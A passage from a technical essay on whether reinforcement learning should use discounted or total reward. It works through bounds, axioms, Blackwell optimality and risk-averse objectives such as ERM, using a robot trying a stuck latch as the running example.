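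Jiang and colleagues study this trade-off for a planner that estimates a model from samples and then finds the best policy for the estimated model. They compare a high γ to an overly flexible curve that fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. With γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions have no effect. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. In a task with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, the number of such policies grows from 1 at γ = 0, if no two actions tie, to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. The planner then has more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of sampling error.

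They also prove a bound on how much value the planner loses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²) √(log(2SAN/δ)/(2n)).

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount, which falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

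The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9, 20 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 170, although no policy in such a task can lose more than 100. For total reward, γₑ is 1, which makes the first term infinite.

The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to 5 randomly chosen states. For each MDP they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. They planned on the estimated models with γ between 0 and 0.99, then scored every policy in the true MDP with γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the pattern.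 Intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

The figure of 0.65 is unlikely to carry over to the delivery robot. In these random MDPs, the starting state soon has little effect on later states, so looking far ahead brings little benefit. The robot takes the two-package trip only when γ is above 0.9923, and at 0.65 a reward ten steps away counts for about 1% of its full value.

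Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to total reward. They scored a planner on its cumulative reward per run in RockSample, a simulated task that ends. Instead of varying γ, they varied how many steps ahead the planner looked. An intermediate depth did best each time, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories per decision rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a newer bound that accounts for more of the task's structure, including how much the choice of action affects the next state. If actions don't affect the next state, the robot loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. Their bound is tighter than the earlier one when the model is fairly accurate or γ is close to 1, but it still requires knowledge of the true task. They conclude only that a shorter horizon "might be beneficial",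 especially when the robot's sensors don't reveal the full state.

### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower discount does in temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. Let V be the current estimate, r the reward and V′ the estimate for the next state. The learner moves V in proportion to r + γV′ − V. If the real target is the undiscounted total, this expression can be rewritten as

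γ × [r/γ + V′ − V − ((1 − γ)/γ)V].

This is the undiscounted update with a factor γ in front, a slightly larger reward and an extra term that pulls V towards zero. Training with a lower discount factor is therefore equivalent to training with a higher one, or with no discounting, plus a penalty on the square of each estimate. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to keep a model from fitting noise. It also biases the estimates. At the latch, a learner with γ = 0.99 converges to −1.83 instead of −2, however much data it has.

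Amit and colleagues first tested the effect on 1,000 random four-by-four grids. When data were scarce, a smaller γ gave better estimates of values defined at γ = 0.99. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid. Even coverage matters because the penalty has little effect on states that the learner rarely visits. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learner's parameters, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well.

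They then trained simulated robots with TD3 for up to 200,000 steps and scored the final policies on undiscounted reward. Each setting had 20 training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 were best, which matches the results for Hopper. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better. The ordinary penalty at γ = 0.999 did better than a lower discount in some tasks and worse in others. So a discount is one of several ways to control noise, and these experiments didn't test how well the others work at γ = 1.

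More recent evidence shows that training at γ = 1 can succeed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a learner adjusts a setting of a genetic algorithm that is searching for a string of all ones. With suitably scaled rewards, γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1 were the two most robust choices for expected running time at three of four problem sizes. With a different reward function, γ = 0.99 learned fastest and most steadily. The best discount therefore depended on the scale of the rewards and the measure of success, as well as the length of the task.

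The designer can plan with a discount and still keep total reward as the objective. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the guidance factor, γ, by cross-validation. The designer fits a model to part of the data, plans with several values of γ, and tests the policies on a model fitted to the rest. In the paper's random MDPs, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. For a task that ends, the designer can score the policies in the test by total reward.

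### What the axioms of rational choice require

The last defence is that a rational person must discount. Pitis credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic account of discounted utility over time, in 1960. Under one of its axioms, stationarity, if two plans begin with the same outcome, removing that outcome and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which plan is better. An undiscounted sum of rewards also satisfies this axiom, so stationarity alone doesn't require γ to be below 1. The reason to discount is that the theory is applied to endless streams of consumption, whose undiscounted sum may be infinite. Pitis adds that most such theories assume that outcomes don't depend on chance, which doesn't fit a latch that opens at random.

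Pitis's own account allows for chance. It compares pairs consisting of a starting state and a policy, and it has seven axioms.

| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A |
| Negative transitivity | If A is no better than B, and B no better than C, then A is no better than C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
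| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and some are worse |
| Irrelevance of unrealisable actions | Two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there |
| Dynamic consistency | The ranking of plans for after an action is the same before and after taking it |
| Horizon continuity | Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes ever closer in value to never switching, as n grows |

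The first six imply that the value of an action equals a reward plus a positive multiple of the expected value of what follows. This multiple serves as γ, but it can vary with the state and action and can exceed 1. Only horizon continuity requires discounting in the long run. If a robot can earn 1 per step forever, working for n steps and then stopping has an undiscounted value of n, which grows without limit as n increases.

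A task that ends can satisfy horizon continuity without a discount. Suppose the robot tries the latch up to n times and then calls a person at a cost of 3. Its expected total is −2 − 0.9ⁿ, which is −2.35 for n = 10 and −2.005 for n = 50. As n grows, this approaches −2, the expected total of a robot that never calls. Pitis proves that terminating tasks with γ = 1 satisfy all seven axioms, so the designer can keep them all without discounting.

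The axioms also don't single out a fixed γ below 1 for tasks that go on forever. Pitis describes a walk along a cliff with three parallel paths, where the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. The values assigned to the routes break none of the axioms, but no three-state MDP with a fixed discount reproduces them.

Pitis also has a result that is more favourable to discounting. For any γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the best policy optimal under that discount and keeps its value the same. For the latch at γ = 0.9, the new rewards are −0.38 for trying and −0.25 for waiting. Trying until the latch opens is then worth −0.38/(1 − 0.81) = −2, as under total reward, and waiting forever is worth −2.5, so the robot no longer waits at the door. But the formula for the new rewards uses the best total, −2, so the designer must solve the original problem first. Pitis also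 warns that the new rewards may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters if the robot never finds the best one.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a person's preferences between finite histories. Four of its axioms are the classical ones for choice under uncertainty: the person can compare any two options, the preferences are transitive, and independence and continuity hold. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. The five axioms hold exactly when a reward and a step-dependent discount can represent the preferences.

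Bowling and colleagues prove that the discount factor is 1 at every step exactly when the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms and a fifth, additivity. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot delivers one package or two, and the robot must make an unrewarded detour before one of these deliveries. With a factor of 0.9 for the detour, delaying the pair gives an average of (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.40, and delaying the single package gives (0.9 + 2)/2 = 1.45. With a factor of 1, both average 1.5, so it doesn't matter which delivery the detour delays, as additivity requires. Their framework also allows a discount equal to 1 until the task ends and 0 from then on, which gives the total reward for the run. *AdaGamma* (2026) uses state-dependent discounts for a different purpose and learns them during training.

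*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that these axioms exclude goals with incomparable values. For example, a designer may be unable to say how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. The objection applies equally to total and discounted reward, since both reduce everything to one number.

Risk aversion can also break the axioms. At α = 0.5, the earlier gamble between +10 and −10 has a CVaR of 6, the same as a sure 6. If each is replaced by a sure 10 with probability one half, the CVaR rises to 8 for the gamble but stays at 6 for the sure 6, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a robot that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Under a heavy penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, and no reward based on the latest step alone can produce that behaviour.

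ERM fits the axioms better. Ranking policies by the ERM of their total reward gives the same order as ranking them by the mean of 1 − exp(−βX). A step with reward r multiplies the value of what follows by exp(−βr). For a try at the latch, the multiplier is about 1.02 when β = 0.1. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom rules out multipliers above 1, but Pitis's axioms allow them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also concludes that some rational preferences need a multiplier as well as a reward. For this cautious robot, the multiplier increases the weight of later losses, whereas a discount would reduce it.

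## Whether a discount factor can stand in for an unknown ending

The constant risk of shutdown that Dewanto and Gallagher mention suggests another argument for discounting. If someone may switch the robot off at any step, a distant reward counts for less because the robot may not be running to collect it. Discounted reward can then be read as shorthand for total reward, with γ as the probability that the task continues for another step. Su and colleagues accept this interpretation for the mean return but reject it for risk-averse objectives. They are right about risk-averse objectives, but even for the mean, the interpretation requires a condition that many robot tasks don't meet.

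### Trading the discount for a coin toss

An MDP that never ends and has a discount factor γ can be converted into a second MDP with the same states, actions and rewards, plus a sink state with zero reward. After each step in the second MDP, the process continues as before with probability γ and goes to the sink with probability 1 − γ. For any policy, the expected total reward in the second MDP equals the expected discounted reward in the first.

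To see why, consider the reward at step t. The process collects it only if the coin has come up "continue" t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. The coin ignores the state and the action, so the fact that the process is still running gives no information about where it has been. Given that it is running, its expected reward at step t is therefore the same E[rₜ] as in the original MDP, and the step contributes γ^t E[rₜ] to the expected total. Adding up the steps gives

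E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …,

which is the discounted criterion. A geometric series bounds the contributions, so it makes no difference whether one sums or averages first.

Su and colleagues state this result as Proposition B.1 and credit the construction to a 1998 book by Eitan Altman. When the reward depends on where a move leads, they divide it by γ and give it only on moves that don't end the task, which leaves its average unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the idea to Derman's 1970 work. It concludes that an endless discounted problem can be seen as one that ends with probability 1, after a geometrically distributed number of steps.

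The construction also works in reverse for the latch task. Each try ends the task with probability 0.1, so the designer can delete the sink, treat the latch as stuck forever, and discount by 0.9. The discounted value is −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2, the same as the mean total reward.

### When the chance of ending varies

The proof holds only if the task has the same probability of ending at every step, whatever the state and the action. Suppose each try at the latch has a reward of −0.2 and opens the door with probability 0.1, and the robot can instead push the door with its shoulder, which has a reward of −0.5 and opens it with probability 0.3. Pushing until the door opens has an expected total of −0.5/0.3, or about −1.67, which is better than the −0.2/0.1 = −2 for trying the latch. If a fixed discount replaces the ending, the values become −0.5/(1 − γ) for pushing and −0.2/(1 − γ) for trying the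 latch. Trying the latch then looks better at every γ, because the model leaves out the only advantage of pushing, which is that it ends the task sooner.

The designer can fix this by letting the discount depend on the action, as Pitis's axioms allow, with 0.9 for a try and 0.7 for a push. *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities* (2017) uses such a factor. But to set these factors, the designer has to know how likely each action is to end the task, and with that knowledge could write the ending into the model directly.

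The chance of ending can also change with time. Suppose half of the doors in a building have latches that open with probability 0.2 per try, the other half have latches that open with probability 0.05, and the robot can't tell them apart. The average number of tries is 12.5, which corresponds to a γ of 0.92. If each try has a reward of −0.2 and calling a person has a reward of −3, the discounted model values trying at −2.5, so the robot never calls. But each failure makes it more likely that the latch is one of those that open less often. The chance that the next try fails rises from 0.875 at the start to about 0.945 after 20 failures. Under total reward, the best plan is to call after the thirteenth failure, when the chance of success on the next try has fallen below 0.2/3.

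A discount that changes from step to step could track the rising chance of continuing. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies such discounts for risk-sensitive learning. It notes that the infinite-horizon problem can break down if the one-step factor approaches 1, as it does under hyperbolic discounting, and caps the factor below 1 to prevent this. For the mixed latches, the factor never exceeds 0.95, so no cap is needed, but the robot would still have to count failures.

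Su and colleagues say that discounting works well as a substitute for a random ending in risk-neutral problems because it "guarantees the same optimal policies". This is true of the MDP they construct, in which the chance of ending at each step is the same in every state. Any discounted MDP can be converted into one that ends, but most tasks that end don't correspond to an MDP with a single fixed discount.

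### What the substitution leaves out

Even when the task continues with the same probability γ after every step, the discounted return matches only the mean of the total reward. If the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … that the process would produce without ending were fixed in advance, only the ending time would be random. The total reward averaged over ending times would then be r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return. Because discounting replaces the total with this average, it leaves out the risk that comes from not knowing when the task will end.

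This makes the discounted model too optimistic for a cautious robot. The function exp(−βx) inside ERM is convex (it curves upwards), so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. The expectation inside ERM is therefore no larger for the discounted return than for the total return, so the discounted return's ERM is at least as high. The same argument works for CVaR and EVaR.

The latch is an extreme case because every try has the same reward, so all the risk comes from when the task ends. The discounted return is −0.2 − 0.18 − 0.162 − … = −2 in every run, so its ERM is −2 at every β.

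The real total is −0.2N, where N is the number of tries. Its ERM depends on the average of exp(0.2βN), which is

0.1e^(0.2β) + 0.9 × 0.1e^(0.4β) + 0.9² × 0.1e^(0.6β) + ….

Each term is 0.9e^(0.2β) times the one before. As long as this ratio is below 1, the series has a finite sum, and

ERM = −(1/β) log[0.1e^(0.2β) / (1 − 0.9e^(0.2β))].

At β = 0.1, the fraction is about 1.247 and its logarithm 0.2207, so the ERM is −2.21. At β = 0.25 it is −2.68. At β = 0.5, the ratio of successive terms is 0.9947, so long runs hardly lose weight at all. The fraction is then 20.7 and the ERM is −6.06. The ratio reaches 1 at β = −log(0.9)/0.2, or about 0.527, and from there on the series diverges and the ERM is minus infinity. (This is a special case of a more general condition on the task and the degree of risk aversion.)

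Su and colleagues use this one-state example, with the same numbers, to prove their Proposition B.2, that the ERM of the discounted return can differ from the ERM of the total. They also plot the two curves, which meet at β = 0, after which one stays flat and the other falls. Their conference poster has the same plot and explicitly limits the equivalence to the risk-neutral case. The formula in their appendix counts one step fewer than the calculation above, so a latch that opens on the first try incurs no penalty. This raises the ERM by 0.2 at every β and doesn't change the threshold of 0.527. But the mean is then −1.8, so the curves meet at β = 0 only if the successful try is counted.

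Risk measures other than ERM are affected too. At α = 0.1, the latch total has a VaR of −4.4, a CVaR of about −6.4 and an EVaR of about −9.4. All three are −2 in the discounted model, because the return there is certain to be −2.

### A robot that never calls for help

Su and colleagues write that modelling a random ending with a discount "leads to dramatically different optimal policies" when the objective is risk-averse. Their one-state example has only one action, so it can't show this. To give the robot a choice, suppose it can also call a person at any time, which ends the task with a reward of −2.4.

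In the discounted model, trying forever has a sure return of −2. Calling is worse, whether at once or after a few tries, so the robot never calls, however large β is. With total reward, trying and calling are equally good at a β of about 0.172, where the ERM of the total from trying is −2.4. A more cautious robot, with a larger β, should call at once. At β = 0.5, the robot in the discounted model still keeps trying, although the ERM of its total reward is −6.06 and calling would give it −2.4 for sure.

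The designer could try to correct this by raising γ. Without an ending, a discount of 0.967 gives −0.2/(1 − 0.967), or about −6.06, which matches the real ERM at β = 0.5. But the right γ changes with β and with the penalty for each try, and above a β of 0.527 no γ below 1 is high enough. Finding the matching γ also requires knowing the ERM of the total reward, so the discount saves no work.

### Discounting a task that really ends

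The example refutes only the use of a discount factor in place of the ending, not the common practice of keeping the ending in the model and also discounting the rewards. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a task that stops and a γ below 1.

With the ending in place and γ = 0.99, a run of N tries has a return of −20(1 − 0.99^N). The mean return is −0.2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about −1.83. No run's return can fall below −20, however long the latch stays stuck, so the ERM can't either.

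| β | γ = 0.9 in place of the ending | Total reward | Real ending, with γ = 0.99 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.83 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −2.68 | −2.23 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −6.06 | −2.84 |
| 1 | −2 | minus infinity | −4.89 |

Adding a discount factor to a model that already includes the unknown ending preserves some of the risk, since long runs are still penalized more than short ones, but it understates the difference. With γ = 0.99, the robot calls for help only if β is above about 0.33, nearly twice the threshold under total reward.

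*Optimal Batching with Abandonment* (2026) proves that in its own stopping problem, the exponential average inside the risk measure is finite under any discount factor below 1, for every degree of risk aversion. The values in the last column are also finite, but for the latch at high β they reflect the discount more than the task. At β = 1, the ERM is −4.89 with γ = 0.99 but about −30 with γ = 0.999, and it falls without limit as γ approaches 1. The undiscounted risk is infinite, which a designer could not tell from the −4.89 alone.

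Adding a discount to a task that already ends can also change the mean objective. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that receive a reward at the end of a run if they have met a goal, and its experiments use γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. If every run has the same length, the discount multiplies all the rewards by the same number and leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. But when runs can stop early, the discount favours early success, as with the delivery robot's short trip, and can rank a fast strategy above a slower one that succeeds more often.

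The paper also gives a sufficient condition for keeping this bias small. If no run lasts more than H steps, a γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the difference between the discounted score and the real probability of success below ξ. For a difference of at most 0.01 in runs of up to 1,000 steps, the condition requires a γ of about 0.99999. The latch has no maximum number of steps, so no γ below 1 meets the condition. The paper points out that setting γ = 1 removes the bias.

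*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns of a worse outcome in planning problems with a goal, in which a discounted planner chooses to go round a cycle forever, much as the robot at the latch chooses to wait. The paper says a careful choice of γ could prevent this, but it treats discounting as a heuristic and instead recommends an explicit termination action at the goal, which serves the same purpose as the sink state.

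### Blackwell optimality

Choosing γ would be easy if every value close enough to 1 gave the right policy. For the mean return, a 1962 result by Blackwell comes close to this. It shows that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy, which is one that is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Tessler and Mannor build on this result.

The proof uses the linear equations V = r + γPV, which give the discounted values of a stationary policy with transition matrix P and reward vector r. Solving them shows that each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. With finitely many states and finitely many deterministic stationary policies, the ranking of the policies therefore stays the same above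 some discount factor below 1.

If every stationary policy ends the task, each policy's discounted value approaches its expected total reward as γ approaches 1. So a policy that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1 has the highest expected total. This condition, called Blackwell optimality, also breaks ties between policies with the same total, as a discount factor very close to 1 does. The delivery robot's critical factor of 0.9923 is such a threshold, and so is the 0.968 above which the robot tries the latch instead of waiting.

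Finding the threshold is harder than proving that it exists. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that researchers had often used the wrong one. In their example, the robot chooses among three actions at the start of a task that ends after a few steps. The actions have discounted values of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action also has a value of 1, so a planner may return it, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. The safe threshold is the one above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. They call it the Blackwell discount factor, and in this example it is 3/4.

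In the same example, the first action is also optimal when the discount factor is below 1/4, and the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can switch any finite number of times, at any chosen discount factors. A designer who gets the same policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore has some evidence, but not proof, that it is the right one.

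They also give the first upper bound on the threshold that needs no assumption about how the states connect, only that the rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. The threshold is below 1 − η, where

η = 1/(2N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S r m^(2S) 4^S.

Here S is the number of states and r/m is the size of the largest reward. The latch with a waiting action has two states, counting the sink, with m = 20 and r = 4. Any γ above 0.968 gives the right policy in this example, but the bound guarantees it only when γ is within about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵ of 1, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1.

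Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, tighten the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They study two-player games, which include MDPs as a special case. They also describe examples, from earlier work and their own, that show how close to 1 γ may have to be. In some tasks with random transitions, 1/(1 − γ) has to be of the order of 2^(n/3) for n states, or about a million for 60 states. The running time of many algorithms for discounted problems grows with 1/(1 − γ), and the number of samples some learning methods need grows with its cube.

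No bound is possible without some limit on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary, as the latch example shows. Suppose calling a person has a reward of −1.9. Calling is then better than trying by total reward, but with a discount the robot calls only if γ is above 0.9942. The threshold rises to 0.9994 if the reward for calling is −1.99, and to 0.99994 if it is −1.999. For any γ below 1, some reward for calling will make the robot choose wrongly. In this example the mistake loses little reward, because the threshold gets close to 1 only when the two options are almost equally good. A designer who wants a good policy, and not necessarily the best one, can often use a γ below the threshold.

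Very high discount factors also cause a numerical problem. Dewanto and Gallagher note that at finite precision, a γ too close to 1 can erase the finer distinctions between policies that Blackwell optimality is supposed to make. They suggest a γ above the threshold but below an upper limit that depends on the implementation. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming avoids the worst of the computational burden, because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But if the model is known and every policy ends the task, the designer can compute the total directly with γ = 1 and doesn't need a threshold.

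Another way to avoid choosing between total and discounted reward is to let the discount fade away during the computation. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with non-negative rewards in which the robot may be able to go round in circles forever. In one example, it can move freely between two states or leave them for a reward of 2. Any value of 2 or more for both states then satisfies the undiscounted equation, and if early samples lead to an estimate of 3, ordinary sweeps never correct it. The paper's method shrinks all the values slightly after each sweep, by fractions that fall to zero but add up to infinity, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Under suitable conditions, the values converge to the smallest solution, here 2, even while the estimates of the model are still improving. The method is for expected returns, so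 it doesn't cover risk aversion.

### Risk aversion that fades with time

Blackwell's proof no longer works under ERM, for two reasons given in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024). The values involve exponentials, so they are no longer ratios of polynomials in γ, and the best discounted policy may have to change with time.

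The policy changes because discounting makes later gambles smaller, and ERM is closer to risk-neutral for small gambles than for large ones. A gamble at step t is multiplied by γ^t in the return, so the robot decides at step t as if its risk aversion were βγ^t instead of β. A robot that is cautious at the start becomes almost risk-neutral later, even though the task has not changed.

Bäuerle and colleagues illustrate this with a choice that comes up every other step. The risky option gives a 50% chance of a reward of 8, and the cautious option gives a sure 1 plus a 10% chance of 8. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, always taking the risky option has an ERM of about 1.21, and always taking the cautious one has an ERM of about 1.53. The best policy takes the cautious option once and the risky one from then on, which gives an ERM of about 1.64. As the discount factor rises, the best policy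 takes the cautious option more times before switching, and without a discount the cautious option is better every time.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, credits Jaquette with proving in 1976 that the best discounted policy under ERM always stops changing after some step. The policy it settles on may be the wrong one, though. In the example, it settles on the risky option at every discount factor from 1/2 up to 1, and the discount factor affects only when it switches. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) examines this difference between what the policy does early and what it does eventually.

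Bäuerle and colleagues prove a version of Blackwell's result that holds for one step at a time. For each step n there is a threshold, which may depend on n, such that at any discount factor above it, the rule the discounted policy uses at step n would be optimal if the robot used it forever. The theorem covers long-run average reward in tasks that never end and whose states mix well, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot whose task ends.

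A small change to the latch task gives the same pattern. Suppose β is 0.25, so that under total reward the robot should call a person, which is worth −2.4, instead of trying the latch, which is worth −2.68. Before reaching the door, the robot must finish an errand that gives zero reward and ends with probability 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the robot tries the latch whenever it arrives, because its risk aversion starts below the threshold of 0.33. With γ = 0.999, it calls if it arrives within roughly the first 300 steps and tries the latch after that. With γ = 0.9999, the switch comes after about 3,700 steps.

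No γ below 1 removes the switch, because the errand can last any number of steps and the robot keeps getting less cautious. In practice a high γ can still be good enough. At γ = 0.999 the robot arrives after the switch in about 5% of runs, and at γ = 0.9999 it practically never does. But the policy then depends on elapsed time, which is irrelevant to the task, and a discount factor so close to 1 loses most of its computational advantages.

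## Whether total reward makes risk-averse policies simpler

A robot that maximises the ERM of a discounted return becomes less cautious as the task goes on, so its policy has to change with time. Su and colleagues prove that under total reward, if every policy ends the task, some stationary policy (one that doesn't change with time) is at least as good as any other for both ERM and EVaR. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024). The result doesn't extend to VaR or CVaR, and some other risk measures give stationary policies even with a discount.

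### Why discounted ERM needs a clock

A planner usually works backwards, finding each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Under a risk measure, this gives the right answer only if the measure can be computed in stages, which is called the tower property. ERM has this property. In the earlier two-stage gamble, the dangerous state has an ERM of about 1.77 at β = 0.1. A fair coin between that and the safe state's sure 10 has an ERM of 5.06, the same as when the whole gamble is evaluated in one step. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, only ERM has the tower property, counting the mean and the worst case as its two extremes.

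Discounting causes trouble because ERM doesn't scale with the stakes. For any positive number c,

ERM of cX at β = c × (ERM of X at cβ).

To check this, write out the left side, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βcX)], and multiply and divide it by c. Moving the discount outside the risk measure at each of t steps therefore turns β into βγ^t, the fading risk aversion of the earlier examples. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use this to write Bellman equations in which each time step has its own risk level:

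vₜ(s) = max over actions a of [ERM at βγ^t of r(s,a) + γvₜ₊₁(S′)].

Here S′ is the random next state. They call this the first exact dynamic programming formulation of the problem. However, in 1987 Chung and Sobel had already studied maximising the expected exponential utility of a discounted return, and that objective ranks policies in the same order.

The best policy therefore depends only on the state and the time step. Hau and colleagues compute it for the first T steps and then switch to the risk-neutral policy, since little risk aversion is left by then. They bound the resulting loss by βγ^(2T)D²/8, where D is the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. If rewards vary by at most 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, T must be at least 470 to keep this bound below 0.01. For a robot with 20 states, the policy for those steps is a table of 9,400 entries, while a stationary policy needs only 20.

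Policies that ignore the time step can perform much worse. Hau and colleagues solved the same problems with β held constant at every step, then simulated 100,000 runs of 100 steps and measured the EVaR at a level corresponding to the worst tenth. Holding β constant lowered EVaR from 303 to 217 on a task about swimming up a river, and from −6.73 to −10 on one about replacing a machine. The loss was small on two inventory tasks.

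Without a discount, γ^t is 1 at every step and β stays where it was. The value of a state no longer depends on when the robot reaches it, and the time index can be dropped:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ERM at β of r(s,a) + v(S′)].

This suggests that a stationary policy is enough, but doesn't prove it, because an equation like this may have several solutions or none.

### The exponential Bellman equation

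Su and colleagues replace v(s) by an exponential value function,

w(s) = −exp(−βv(s)).

This is minus the average of exp(−βX), where X is the reward still to come from state s. Maximising w also maximises ERM. A step with reward r multiplies the value of what follows by exp(−βr), as in the earlier discussion of axioms.

For a given stationary policy, let B be a matrix with one row and one column for each state other than the sink. Its entry for a move from s to s′ is the probability of that move times exp(−βr), where r is the reward for the move. The vector b holds the same product for moves from s into the sink, after which there is nothing left to multiply. The policy's exponential values then satisfy

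w = Bw − b,

which is an ordinary system of linear equations. To find the best policy, the planner uses the operator

(Lw)(s) = max over actions a of [Σ Bₐ(s,s′) w(s′) − bₐ(s)],

where Bₐ and bₐ are the entries for action a, and looks for a w that L leaves unchanged.

In the risk-neutral equations, the probabilities that multiply the next values add up to at most 1 in each row. The rows of B can add up to more, because a negative reward makes exp(−βr) larger than 1. One sweep with L can then increase the largest error, so the usual contraction argument fails. But repeated multiplication by B still shrinks any error in the long run if the policy's ERM is finite from every state.

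### An example with two states

Suppose the robot can also oil the stuck latch. In the "dry" state, each try has a reward of −0.2 and opens the door with probability 0.1, as before. Oiling has a reward of −1.8 and always leads to the "oiled" state, where each try still has a reward of −0.2 but opens the door with probability 0.5.

The mean total is −2 for trying without oil and −1.8 − 0.4 = −2.2 for oiling first, so a risk-neutral robot does not use oil. For a robot with β = 0.25, each try multiplies what follows by exp(0.05) = 1.051, and oiling multiplies it by exp(0.45) = 1.568.

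| State and action | Entry of B for "dry" | Entry of B for "oiled" | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, try | 0.9 × 1.051 = 0.946 | 0 | 0.1 × 1.051 = 0.105 |
| Dry, oil | 0 | 1.568 | 0 |
| Oiled, try | 0 | 0.5 × 1.051 = 0.526 | 0.526 |

The oiled state has only one action, so its value comes from w = 0.526w − 0.526, which gives w = −1.108. In the dry state, trying until the latch opens gives −0.105/(1 − 0.946), or −1.952 with unrounded entries. Oiling gives 1.568 × −1.108 = −1.738, which is higher. Trying once and then oiling gives −1.749, so the robot should oil at once. Converting back with v = −(1/β) log(−w) gives an ERM of −2.21 for oiling and −2.68 for trying until the latch opens. Oiling is better at any β above about 0.099.

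Su and colleagues adapt three standard algorithms to the exponential equation. One of them, value iteration, applies L repeatedly. If it starts with w = −1 in both states, which corresponds to no further reward, the result after t sweeps is the best achievable score when the task stops after t steps whether or not the door is open. For the first 26 sweeps, the best action in the dry state is to try, because running out of time carries no penalty. From the 27th sweep on, the best action is to oil, and the values hardly change after that. An artificial horizon of 20 steps would therefore have given the wrong policy.

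Policy iteration alternates between solving the linear equations for one policy and improving that policy. For the starting policy, "always try", the solution is −1.952 for dry and −1.108 for oiled. With these values, oiling looks better in the dry state, so the policy changes. The solution for the new policy is −1.738 for dry and −1.108 for oiled. No further change improves the policy, so the algorithm stops.

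The starting policy must have a finite ERM. At β = 0.6, the entry of B for trying in the dry state is 1.015, and solving the linear equation gives a w of about +7.6. But w is minus an average of exponentials, so it can't be positive, and its true value here is minus infinity. Because +7.6 is higher than any valid w, a program that didn't check for this error would keep trying without oil.

The third algorithm is a linear program. It looks for the smallest possible sum of the w(s) subject to

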